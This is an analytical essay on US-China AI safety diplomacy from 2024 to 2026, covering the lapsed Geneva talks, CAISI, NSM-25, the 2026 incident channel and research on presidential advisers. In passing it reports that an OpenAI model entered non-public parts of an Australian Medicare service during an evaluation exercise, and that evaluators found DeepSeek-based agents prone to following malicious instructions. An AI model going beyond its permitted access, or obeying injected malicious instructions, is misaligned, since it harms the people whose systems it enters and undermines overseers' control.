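Trump's officials may have been consistent across both terms in accepting voluntary principles and opposing regulation, because the circumstances had changed. In 2019 ChatGPT did not exist, European legislators had not yet passed their AI Act, and endorsing "trustworthy AI" cost American companies nothing. By 2025 the same words might lead to binding rules. This explanation is plausible and also fits the incident channel with China. But the same general attitude led to support for international principles in one term and scorn for them in the next, so a forecaster also needs to know how an administration will apply its views to the diplomacy of the day.

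### What became of each track

The table gives the position on inauguration day and thirteen months later.

| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI talks with China | One round, eight months earlier | No second round | Lapsed |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Two months old | Neither government had withdrawn it | Carried on, on paper |
| AI Safety Institute | Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Still testing models, as CAISI | Renamed |
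| Testing network | United States in the chair | United States a member, Britain coordinating | Renamed, with a smaller American role |
| AI summits | United States had signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul | Refused the Paris text, endorsed the one in New Delhi | Broken off, then resumed |
| United Nations | Sponsor of the General Assembly's first AI resolution | Voting against the UN's scientific panel on AI | Reversed |
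| NSM-25 | Three months old | Still formally in force | Outlived the handover by sixteen months |

The US refusal to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI is the most famous item here and one of the harder ones to interpret. About 60 governments, including China's, signed. Britain also declined, although it had founded the summit series, ran a larger safety institute than the American one, and had stayed interested in the subject after changing government seven months earlier. British officials complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little about national security. Some AI safety advocates also disliked the statement because it had so little about safety in it. Vance's speech made an American refusal predictable, but the statement was hardly a safety agreement, so the US was not refusing to sign one.

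The next summit was held in New Delhi in February 2026. Kratsios led the American delegation and repeated that the administration rejected global governance of AI. The United States then joined China and more than 80 other countries and organisations in endorsing the summit's declaration, which called for secure and trustworthy AI in general and voluntary terms. Someone forecasting from the Paris speech alone would not have thought this likely. The most likely explanation is that the Indian hosts wrote a text that gave Washington nothing to object to. If so, the American position had changed less than the endorsement suggests.

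At the UN the change was larger and more lasting. Under Biden, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, with China as a co-sponsor, and then co-sponsored a Chinese resolution. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the United States cast one of only two votes against appointing the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The preference-based forecast did very well here. The administration's dislike of international organisations was much older than its views on AI, which may be why it predicted the administration's conduct better.

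In his address to the General Assembly, a day before Kratsios spoke, Trump proposed an AI system for verifying compliance with the ban on biological weapons and said that the UN could play a constructive part. The proposal would use AI for arms control without placing limits on AI itself, but it is hard to reconcile with a complete rejection of international work on AI.

The AI Safety Institute continued its work after the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* describes a shift in the institute's mission towards standards, national security and competitiveness. Its new instructions included guarding American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. Under Biden, the institute had sought common approaches to safety with other countries, so on paper this was a large change in its diplomatic agenda.

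In practice, testing continued after the handover. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that agents built on them were much more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. That month OpenAI and Anthropic each described how CAISI and its British counterpart had found weaknesses in their systems. The institute had started with agreements with those two companies, and by mid-2026 Asia Society counted five agreements. The DeepSeek evaluation does suggest one difference between the administrations. Biden's officials mostly presented testing as a shared project, while Trump's also use it to show that Chinese models are worse.

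The institute's staff still had reasons to worry. After the White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's head in April 2026, the Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Even if a body's work continues through a handover, a single decision can still remove its director or its right to publish.

Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, changing the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the United States renamed its institute. The same party governed Britain throughout, so some of the change in vocabulary would probably have happened in Washington under any president.

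The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) announced a new phase of cooperation on AI safety in its founding mission statement, and it kept its name until the San Diego meeting. BABL AI's *U.S. to Host Inaugural International AI Safety Institutes Meeting*, a post on the auditing company's blog, mentions an earlier meeting in Canada in the middle of that year. The United States gave up the coordinating role, but an administration trying to leave the network would have been unlikely to host its members in San Diego.

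The new name emphasizes measurement and evaluation, which is close to what some supporters of the network had hoped for. On the day of the first meeting, Haven (2024) advised the members in *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy* to present the network as a place to share testing methods and to avoid appearing to set rules. If the members chose the name partly to keep the Americans comfortable, the renaming is a sign of both how much they valued American membership and what the Americans would no longer say.

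### A directive that outlived its author

NSM-25 looks like the clearest case of continuity because it stayed in force until June 2026, when Trump rescinded it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He could have replaced it at any time without asking Congress, and in his first week he had ordered a review that covered it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the change describes the old directive as burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

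The memorandum's sixteen months of formal survival are weak evidence that anybody was following it. Shaw had pointed out before the inauguration that Trump could tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of it, with no announcement. The obvious test is the State Department's strategy on international norms, which was due ten days after Vance's speech. Officials probably did not hurry to finish a plan for promoting the norms he had just mocked.

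Trump's document keeps much of the domestic part of Biden's in different words. It requires military and intelligence agencies to use systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and to develop standard methods for testing them. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed, which most safety researchers would recognise as part of their subject.

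Most of the diplomacy ended. Biden had devoted a section to international governance, and the nearest equivalent in the published text of Trump's replacement is half a paragraph. It directs intelligence agencies to study foreign AI, including foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten the United States, and the State Department to write a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. In October 2024 American diplomats were assigned to spread norms and work out how to engage competitors. By June 2026 they were instead to warn allies about those competitors and, in some cases, about other countries' rules.

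The lists of addressees also differ. Biden sent his memorandum to the ambassador to the UN and the Commerce Secretary, among many others, but Trump sent his to neither of them, although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

But Trump signed the new memorandum a month after he and Xi discussed AI in Beijing, and three months before they agreed on an incident channel. Although the memorandum was the administration's most recent and most formal statement on AI and national security, a forecast based on it would have been wrong about the September agreement. The talks were proceeding separately, under the Treasury Secretary.

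### Why the Geneva talks lapsed

People give two explanations for the end of the Geneva talks. One is that the new administration did not want to talk about AI safety. The other is that the people who ran the talks left with Biden, and nobody remained to arrange the next round. For the next handover, forecasters should study the new team's attitudes if the first explanation is right, but look at who will be responsible for the talks if the second is.

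Sullivan, the main source for the first, told the Times that during the transition he had urged Trump's team to pick up the dialogue, and that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". He found their outlook "far more laissez-faire". Days before the inauguration, he also told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI. The new officials therefore knew that the channel existed and that their predecessors thought it worth keeping.

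He has a stake in this account, since the channel was largely his and it may be easier for him to believe that his successors neglected something valuable than that the channel was not working. But the administration's own statements in early 2025 fit what he says. He also describes a lack of interest, which is milder than hostility. Trump's officials do not seem to have announced that the talks were over, and they probably did not need to.

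Asia Society prefers the staffing explanation, because no institution with both expertise and authority supported the channel. After Chhabra and Center left and the envoy post disappeared, nobody was responsible for clearing an agenda with other departments or pressing China for an answer.

The rest of the record gives this some support. The testing network, which had permanent staff at NIST, survived. So did an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its participants keep their places when the presidency changes hands, and according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), it continued through periods of heightened tension. But these comparisons are limited evidence, because a president with no interest in official safety talks with Beijing could have left both alone. China doesn't belong to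 the testing network, and an unofficial dialogue commits neither government to anything.

Timing is a better test of whether staff losses explain the gap in talks. Biden's officials had no AI channel with China in November 2023 and held a meeting in May 2024, so it took them about six months to build one. A new team that wanted to continue could presumably have replaced Chhabra and Center in about the same time. The gap lasted until at least May 2026, sixteen months after the inauguration. Losing the staff might explain the first six months or so, but it is hard to see how it explains the other ten.

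The way talks resumed also counts against the staffing explanation. By Asia Society's own account, neither government had yet built the institutions that were missing at Geneva, and there was still no envoy post. Officials began discussing an emergency channel anyway, after both governments became alarmed by the ability of an Anthropic model called Mythos to break into computer systems. Interest at the top had changed, but the bureaucracy was mostly the same. If a shortage of suitable staff had kept the Americans away in 2025, it should have kept them away in the spring of 2026 as well.

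Lack of interest is therefore the better explanation, but staffing probably affected how the talks ended. No permanent office ran the dialogue, so indifference was enough to end it. If one had, an official would have drafted a proposal for a second round and sent it up for a decision. Trump's appointees would then have had to accept or refuse it, and perhaps a few of them would have agreed to it.

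Both explanations assume that the channel was working well until January 2025, which is doubtful. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that both governments had expressed satisfaction after Geneva, but they held no second round before Biden left office. Sullivan believes that Xi and his foreign minister authorised the talks sincerely but felt much less urgency than the Americans did. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were as unconcerned about advanced AI as they claimed, and thinks they had fallen behind. In either case, Beijing had little reason in 2024 to hurry into another round that it expected to focus on limiting a technology in which it was trying to catch up. Even if Kamala Harris had won the election and kept Chhabra and Center in their jobs, another meeting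 would have required Xi's agreement.

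## How AI safety talks with China began in 2026 under the same president

Xi agreed to talks in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. By late November the two presidents had met three times, and the administration that let the Geneva talks lapse now had an AI dialogue with China, a promise of an incident channel, and an understanding about AI in warfare. Trump, Vance and Kratsios were all still in office. The change came sixteen months after the handover, so the handover can't explain it.

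### Beijing, May 2026

On the Sunday before the summit, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted to open a conversation with China about AI and that "we should establish a channel of communication on that matter." Officials told the Times that quiet discussions about an emergency channel had already begun. But expectations were low. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told the Times that there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance.

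Bessent went further on 14 May, during the summit. He told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices for stopping non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters). He also said that the United States would put its own practices and values into these models and "roll those out to the world", which seems inconsistent with a joint project.

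The official American account, a White House fact sheet dated 17 May and titled *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths, Iran, North Korea, and two new bodies for managing trade and investment.

Two days later China confirmed part of what Bessent had said. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. He gave no date and, in the remarks Xinhua quoted, did not mention a protocol on non-state actors. Washington still had not issued a matching statement when CSIS analysts wrote about the summit the following week. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, Trump's comments on the flight home suggested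 that the two sides had said very little about AI beyond working together on safety standards.

The fact sheet doesn't mention an AI dialogue, and the reason is unclear. Its title refers to results for workers, farmers and industry, so the White House may have considered the dialogue off the subject. Or it may not have been ready to endorse the idea formally. Either way, anyone relying on formal American documents in May would have missed the reversal, because the evidence for it was a television interview and a Chinese press briefing.

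Unconfirmed US media reports were a better guide to the topics of the talks. According to The Wire China, they had named three AI topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Bessent's protocol addressed misuse, and the governments took up the other two topics in September and November.

### From a proposal to a channel

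Between the first two summits, the administration settled its policy on testing AI models. Bessent had advised colleagues that the government should review new models before release, which angered much of Silicon Valley. In early May, the White House assured companies that any review would be voluntary, and Trump's executive order in June let them decide whether to submit a model for testing before release. When Bessent later proposed discussing such tests with China, his own government had just endorsed them.

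According to Asia Times, Reuters reported the planned talks on 21 July, four days after Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at an AI conference in Shanghai.

Bessent's public statements over the summer gave little sign of what he would propose. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he told a Breitbart event that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

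Twelve days later, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. Trade came first on the agenda, because a tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November and Washington wanted more rare-earth magnets (*US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). Afterwards Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026).

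The White House announced the outcome late on 25 September, after Xi's state visit. According to the American and Chinese texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The dialogue's next exchange is due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one.

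The announcement created the dialogue but only committed the two countries to setting up the channel. In November, Bessent was still describing the channel as something they were establishing, and it may not be working yet. The September texts are also vaguer than the American proposal. They refer to incidents of any kind, whereas Bessent had spoken in New York of incidents that could affect national security, which is at least a rough threshold. The negotiators may have failed to agree on a definition, or they may have run out of time, since they had less than a week.

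Kratsios tried to limit how the deal was interpreted, writing on X that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) added that the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance said the same day that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. His view of regulation had apparently not changed since Paris.

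### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He said that it would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). So far the topics he named are only American proposals, since China's public summary did not list them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

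Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump that day opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that both men favoured cooperation, but its account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

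Bessent made the statement on military AI on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne quotes three versions of it from that interview. In the first, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". In the third, he said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

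These are different commitments. The first would forbid things both navies already do, since their warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. The third forbids starting a major operation without a human, which would mean letting software begin a war, and no government is known to want that. If the presidents agreed to the third version, neither gave anything up. "Involved" is also vague, and could mean that an officer approves each strike or that one watches a screen. The 2024 Lima statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it was much clearer, and both governments published it.

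*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by 28 November, neither side had explained how the military commitment would work. It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for a separate session, and they may have counted the presidents' hour together as the exchange.

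The following table sets out the position at the end of November.

| Commitment | What the governments have said | What they have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol on misuse by non-state actors (May) | Bessent announced it in an interview | Its text, and whether it survives as part of the dialogue |
| AI dialogue (May and September) | Both governments announced it | Who attends, how often, and an agenda that both have published |
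| Incident channel (September) | Both agreed to establish it | Which incidents count, who staffs it, what happens after an alert, and when it starts |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Bessent described it after the meeting | Whether it covers every decision or only major operations, and what involvement means |

Neither government has publicly described a way to verify any of this. Verification matters little for the dialogue but a great deal for the military commitment, because outside observers can see a soldier at a console but can't tell whether anyone would follow the soldier's decisions.

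The missing threshold is the channel's main weakness. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, an American official might reasonably have decided that the incident was no threat to national security and not used the channel. A Chinese official who found an American model inside a government system would want to know within hours whether someone had sent it.

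Washington would also have to know about the incident, so in a case like this the company would have to notice and report it quickly.

The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Officials have left mostly trade issues for the summit: tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce, which now runs to 10 January 2027. The United States, as host, has already told the G20 its position on AI governance, so any progress on the channel would probably come from the two presidents' own meeting.

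### What had changed by May

A cause of the reversal must have come before May 2026 and been absent in 2025. Several proposed explanations fail one of these conditions or meet them only technically.

Mythos passes both tests. Anthropic gave only a limited group access to the model in the spring of 2026, after it proved able to find serious weaknesses in widely used software. Banks and other companies hurried to repair their systems, and the Treasury worked with the eleven largest banks to make sure they did. The Times reported that Bessent came away from a meeting with bank leaders "spooked" and then advised reviews of future models. These events form a fairly complete link between Mythos and Bessent's announcement of the protocol. The protocol's aim of keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists is also what someone worried about Mythos and the banks would want.

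The officials who spoke to the Times before the summit named Mythos as the prompt, as did some outside specialists. In DigiChina's Stanford forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote that the model had at least partly driven the momentum before the summit. These accounts all date from the same few weeks, though, and people who follow the same news tend to give the same explanation.

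Mythos also seems to have changed minds in Beijing. According to Lee, Chinese officials were sceptical at first, treating the model's reported abilities as American hype or as an excuse to restrict access. They then began to worry that American companies might build powerful cyber tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed and China unable to test its defences. Jake Sullivan, who had found the Chinese less worried than the Americans in 2024, told the Times that the Chinese now felt more urgency and had a greater stake in the subject.

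Chinese interest is therefore part of the explanation, but it is hard to separate from Mythos. It is also hard to say who wanted the talks more, because each side told its own public that the other had sought them. Bessent said that Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think there would be any talks if China were leading. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Officials' actions are more informative than these accounts. The Americans raised the emergency channel before Beijing and proposed the notification mechanism in New York, while China was first to announce the dialogue officially.

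There is a strong case that the trade truce made the talks possible, but a weaker one that it started them. Trump and Xi reached the truce in Busan, South Korea, in the autumn of 2025, after a trade fight that had briefly pushed tariffs above 100 per cent. It was already softening American security policy before Mythos was publicly known. In December 2025, according to CSIS, the administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a set of intrusions into telecom networks that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data, because officials feared that sanctions would endanger the trade deal. An administration willing to hold back sanctions to protect the truce would probably also be open to a dialogue that required it to give up little.

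But neither the Busan meeting nor the six months after it led to AI talks, which favours Mythos as the trigger. The timing alone would also fit a dialogue that resulted entirely from the truce, since it might have had to wait until Trump and Xi next met, in May. The reports of alarm in the weeks before that summit make it unlikely that the truce was the only cause.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that in 2024 Beijing treated AI talks largely as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, much as it had used climate talks. If it still does, better trade relations would themselves increase China's interest in talking about AI, which is another reason not to count the truce and Chinese interest as separate causes.

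AI companies called for coordination both before and after the shift. The Times reported that the people in the industry who most feared superintelligence had told the administration that talks with China were an existential necessity. Industry insiders were also recommending narrow deals on specific risks, which the administration went on to make. But a Tsinghua University scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina gave similar advice, including a way to communicate about AI incidents, and called a sweeping framework unrealistic. Advisers on both sides were recommending the easiest option, so the governments' choice of it is weak evidence that the advice influenced them. The companies were also divided. Even inside Anthropic, some people worried that Beijing would use talks to constrain American industry.

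Only the timing suggests that David Sacks's departure helped bring about the talks. Sacks, a venture capitalist and prominent critic of AI regulation, left as White House AI adviser in March, two months before the Beijing meeting. His departure might have made it easier for others to raise the subject of safety rules. But neither the Times's account of the reversal nor the specialists in DigiChina's forum mention him, and the president still opposed rules after Sacks left.

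The June executive order came too late to explain what happened in May. The order and the talks more likely both arose from the alarm about Mythos and Bessent's push for reviews. The order may have helped in the autumn by giving US negotiators a testing policy to discuss.

Some causes were specific to September. Calls for tighter regulation had been growing for weeks in politics and the industry. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), also pointed to a growing number of incidents involving frontier systems. Bessent's May protocol addressed criminals who get hold of a model. A channel for incidents makes more sense if officials also worry about what a model might do while its own developers are running it.

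### What had not changed

Trump said much the same things about AI throughout. He resisted calls to slow development, because a pause would help China catch up. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a report on the Washington summit, contrasts his repeated dismissals of AI as a threat to humanity with Xi's more measured tone. In Shenzhen, on the day he met Xi, Trump again objected to global rules.

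Chip policy also changed, but its timing did not follow the diplomacy. The administration agreed to sales of the H200 in December 2025, and by the Beijing summit it had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the chip. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened controls again and extended them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two leaders still held hands and hugged briefly.

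Export controls dominated the Geneva talks in 2024. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said officials did not discuss chip controls in Beijing, and new controls did not stop the presidents from meeting in Shenzhen or discussing AI there. So far there is little sign that either government is tying AI safety to chip controls. However, the talks have not yet required much of either government, and China would have more reason to raise chip controls if the United States wanted something China found hard to accept.

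### Whether only the perceived risk changed

One reading of 2026 is that the administration's preferences never changed. In both February 2025 and November 2026 it disliked rules and wanted to win, but in between it came to think an AI disaster was more likely.

A simple calculation shows why this could be enough. Let *p* be the chance of a serious AI incident between the two countries in a given year, *L* the damage it would do, and *r* the share of that damage an agreement would prevent. The agreement is worth having if *p* × *r* × *L* exceeds its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is 1,000, that an incident channel prevents a tenth of the damage and costs 2, and that global rules prevent half and cost 50.

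If officials put *p* at 1 per cent, the channel is worth 1 and the rules are worth 5. Neither value outweighs the drawbacks, so officials want neither the channel nor the rules. If they raise *p* to 5 per cent, the channel is worth 5 and the rules are worth 25. They dislike rules as much as before and still reject them, but they now accept the channel.

This matches the record quite well, including the parts that look inconsistent. It explains why Kratsios welcomed dialogue and attacked global governance in the same post, and why the domestic testing scheme is voluntary. It also predicts that a much worse scare than Mythos should push the administration towards commitments it now rejects, because officials in the example would want global rules too once *p* passed 10 per cent. If the administration still refused them after such a scare, the prediction would fail, and its objection to rules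 would look like a matter of principle that does not respond to risk.

This interpretation can explain almost any outcome unless there is evidence of what officials thought the risk was, apart from the policies they adopted. There is some evidence of this kind for Bessent. He was working with the banks and arguing for model reviews before he announced anything in Beijing, and he did so against the wishes of an industry the administration usually tried to please.

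An agreement may also have become politically easier. In the spring of 2025, with tariffs above 100 per cent, a president who proposed a hotline to Beijing would have looked weak to many of his own supporters. A year later, the president was going to Beijing on a state visit. Easier politics would make the channel worthwhile even if nobody's estimate of the risk from AI had changed. Probably the politics became easier and the perceived risk rose, and the alarm in the weeks before the summit suggests that the rise in perceived risk determined the timing.

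The administration's stated position on AI safety talks changed, while its stated position on rules stayed the same. Vance said in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and fifteen months later a senior official said that the United States should establish a channel with China to discuss it.

There is little evidence that Trump himself changed his mind. Bessent said in November that the president had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). But Trump was still playing down the danger in the week he agreed to the channel, and his remark in Shenzhen about harmful elements is about the strongest concern he has expressed in public. He may have become more worried than he lets on, or he may equally have approved something that his Treasury Secretary wanted, that Xi was willing to accept, and that required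 him to give up nothing.

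## How advisers and appointees affect what presidents decide

If Trump approved the September agreement mainly because Bessent wanted it, forecasters who read the president's speeches in early 2025 should have studied Bessent instead. Political scientists have argued for more than fifty years about how much a president's subordinates shape foreign policy. The best evidence is recent and comes from declassified records of Cold War meetings.

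### Three models of who decides

In the leader model, the president's own views determine policy decisions. Presidents make the final decision, choose their advisers and control who comes to meetings. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson kept his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions about Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalation. Advisers may talk a lot under such a president, but they don't change his mind.

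In the office model, advice depends on the adviser's department, or "where you stand depends on where you sit". A defence secretary will argue for the Pentagon's interests, whoever holds the job. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) made bargaining among such officials central to the study of foreign policy. Bendor and Hammond later objected that a president can order and dismiss these officials, so it is unclear why he would have to bargain with them. Malis's *Foreign Policy Appointments* (2023) starts from that objection.

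In the adviser model, the advice a president receives depends on the adviser's own disposition, especially hawkishness, a lasting tendency to distrust rivals and to favour force or pressure over accommodation. Two secretaries of state can therefore give opposite advice despite holding the same post.

| Model | What a forecaster should study | What to expect at a handover | What could change policy in mid-term |
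|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | The president's own statements and record | Change, as far as the two presidents differ | The president changes his mind |
| Office | Which department leads | Continuity, unless the new president picks a different department | The job passes to another department |
| Adviser | Who gets the jobs, and who speaks in meetings | Nothing definite until the appointments are known | People leave or arrive |

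Forecasts of AI diplomacy based on policy preferences usually mix the leader model with the adviser model. Anyone who relied on Vance's Paris speech to make such a forecast assumed either that he spoke for Trump or that he would have influence when AI diplomacy came up.

### Inside 2,685 meetings

*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test so far of the leader and adviser models. The researchers collected records of 2,685 meetings at which American officials discussed foreign policy between 1947 and 1988, under eight presidents from Truman to Reagan. Of these, 791 were formal NSC meetings and the rest were informal talks between presidents and advisers. The researchers split the records into 104,504 separate contributions by 1,134 people.

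They then had to estimate how hawkish each person was without using the advice he gave, since that would make the argument circular. Most of the 1,134 had never answered a questionnaire, but 2,119 other members of the foreign policy elite had answered one in 1976. Fifteen of its questions measured hawkishness, including questions about whether the United States should use force to stop the spread of communism, whether the domino theory was valid, and whether limits on air power had lost the war in Vietnam. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict these answers from biographical facts such as education, party and military service, then used it to estimate how hawkish the people in the meetings were.

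On a scale from 0 to 1, being a serving military officer raised predicted hawkishness by about 0.15 and being a Republican by 0.09, while a doctorate lowered it by 0.09. For senior officials, the researchers adjusted the effect of party over time because Democrats were the more hawkish party early in the Cold War. Among survey respondents not used to train the model, its predictions correlated with the real answers at 0.53. That is respectable for a prediction based on a CV, but it leaves more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained. The model also scores strong hawks and strong doves as more moderate than they were.

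To measure the outcome, research assistants went through every meeting and listed the decisions that the president approved and that could visibly affect foreign policy, excluding calls for further study. They found 950 decisions aimed at adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, such as a threat or an increase in military spending, and 248 were cooperative.

In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of presidents' contributions sought information or opinions, and participants openly disagreed in 64 per cent of the meetings. In another sample, people at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than people at the 20th.

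The researchers averaged the advisers' hawkishness in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more. Their main result was that moving from the least to the most hawkish set of advisers more than tripled the expected number of conflictual decisions. When they instead used a simple average of everyone who spoke, including the president, the expected number rose by a factor of more than six.

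Those comparisons are between extremes, and a forecaster will usually want to know the effect of a smaller change. The estimated coefficient on advisers' hawkishness is 2.98. Because the model is exponential, a rise of 0.1 in the weighted average increases the expected number of conflictual decisions by about 35 per cent (*e*^0.298 ≈ 1.35), with an uncertainty range of 12 to 62 per cent. If one adviser does a fifth of the advisers' talking and the president replaces him with someone 0.2 more hawkish, the average rises by 0.04 and the expected number of conflictual decisions rises by about 13 per cent. On these estimates, a single appointment matters but would rarely transform policy.

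The president's own hawkishness was not systematically related to the decisions. In the simplest analysis, more hawkish presidents made fewer conflictual decisions, but this relationship disappeared with the full set of controls. The lack of a systematic relationship is much weaker evidence against the leader model than the adviser result is for the adviser model. The study covered only eight presidents, as the researchers acknowledge, so one unusual president could hide a real effect. The conflictual decisions were also spread unevenly, with 329 of the 702 coming from Eisenhower's administration and 12 from Carter's.

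### Whether hawkish meetings cause hawkish decisions

Hawkish advisers and conflictual decisions could be correlated even if the advisers had no influence. A hawkish president might hire hawks. A president who had already decided to be tough on Cuba might invite hawks to the meeting on Cuba. Or hawks might speak up more after an attack, when any group would choose a hard line.

To account for hiring, Jost and colleagues compared meetings within the same administration, which holds the president constant. The adviser coefficient changed little, from 2.98 to 3.13. To account for who was invited to meetings, they recorded and controlled for the agenda topic of every contribution. They also controlled for recent military challenges to the United States, American power, and the number and experience of the people present from each part of the national security bureaucracy.

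A separate test, which did not use the meetings, found the same association between the monthly hawkishness of the NSC's senior members and American involvement in militarised disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force between states. This helps because members hold their posts whether or not the president invites them to a particular conversation. A president might still promote hawks because he expects conflict. But hiring, invitations and dangerous times would all have to line up to produce the whole pattern, which seems fairly unlikely.

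### How much advisers differ within one administration

Hawkishness varied far more among the people serving one president than between administrations. This is probably the most important finding for a handover, because the election result gives a forecaster little information about how hawkish any particular adviser will be.

Jost and colleagues' estimates of the intraclass correlation, the share of total variation in scores that comes from differences between groups, range from 0.037 to 0.179. The groups here are administrations, so knowing which president someone served would account for between about 4 and 18 per cent of the variation in hawkishness.

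The paper expresses this as 5.6 to 27 times as much variation within administrations as between them. This seems to be a small slip, because those figures are 1/ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation, and 1/ρ is the ratio of total variation to variation between administrations. The ratio of variation within administrations to variation between them is (1 − ρ)/ρ, which gives 4.6 to 26 and doesn't change the conclusion.

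It's less clear what the result implies about how presidents choose people. Every administration has generals and diplomats, and serving as an officer affects the score more than any other single factor. Scores would therefore vary a good deal within each administration even if every president filled the political posts with people who agreed with him. The scores also can't distinguish between two people with the same biography. If a president interviewed ten Republican lawyers of the same age and picked the one who shared his views on Moscow, all ten would have had the same score.

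The finding is therefore better evidence that presidents hear from a mixed group than that they set out to appoint one. The mix matters for forecasting whether or not presidents intended it, because in an administration with both hawks and doves, policy can change when a different person gets the president's attention, even without an election or a change in what the president says.

### Why a president might appoint someone unlike himself

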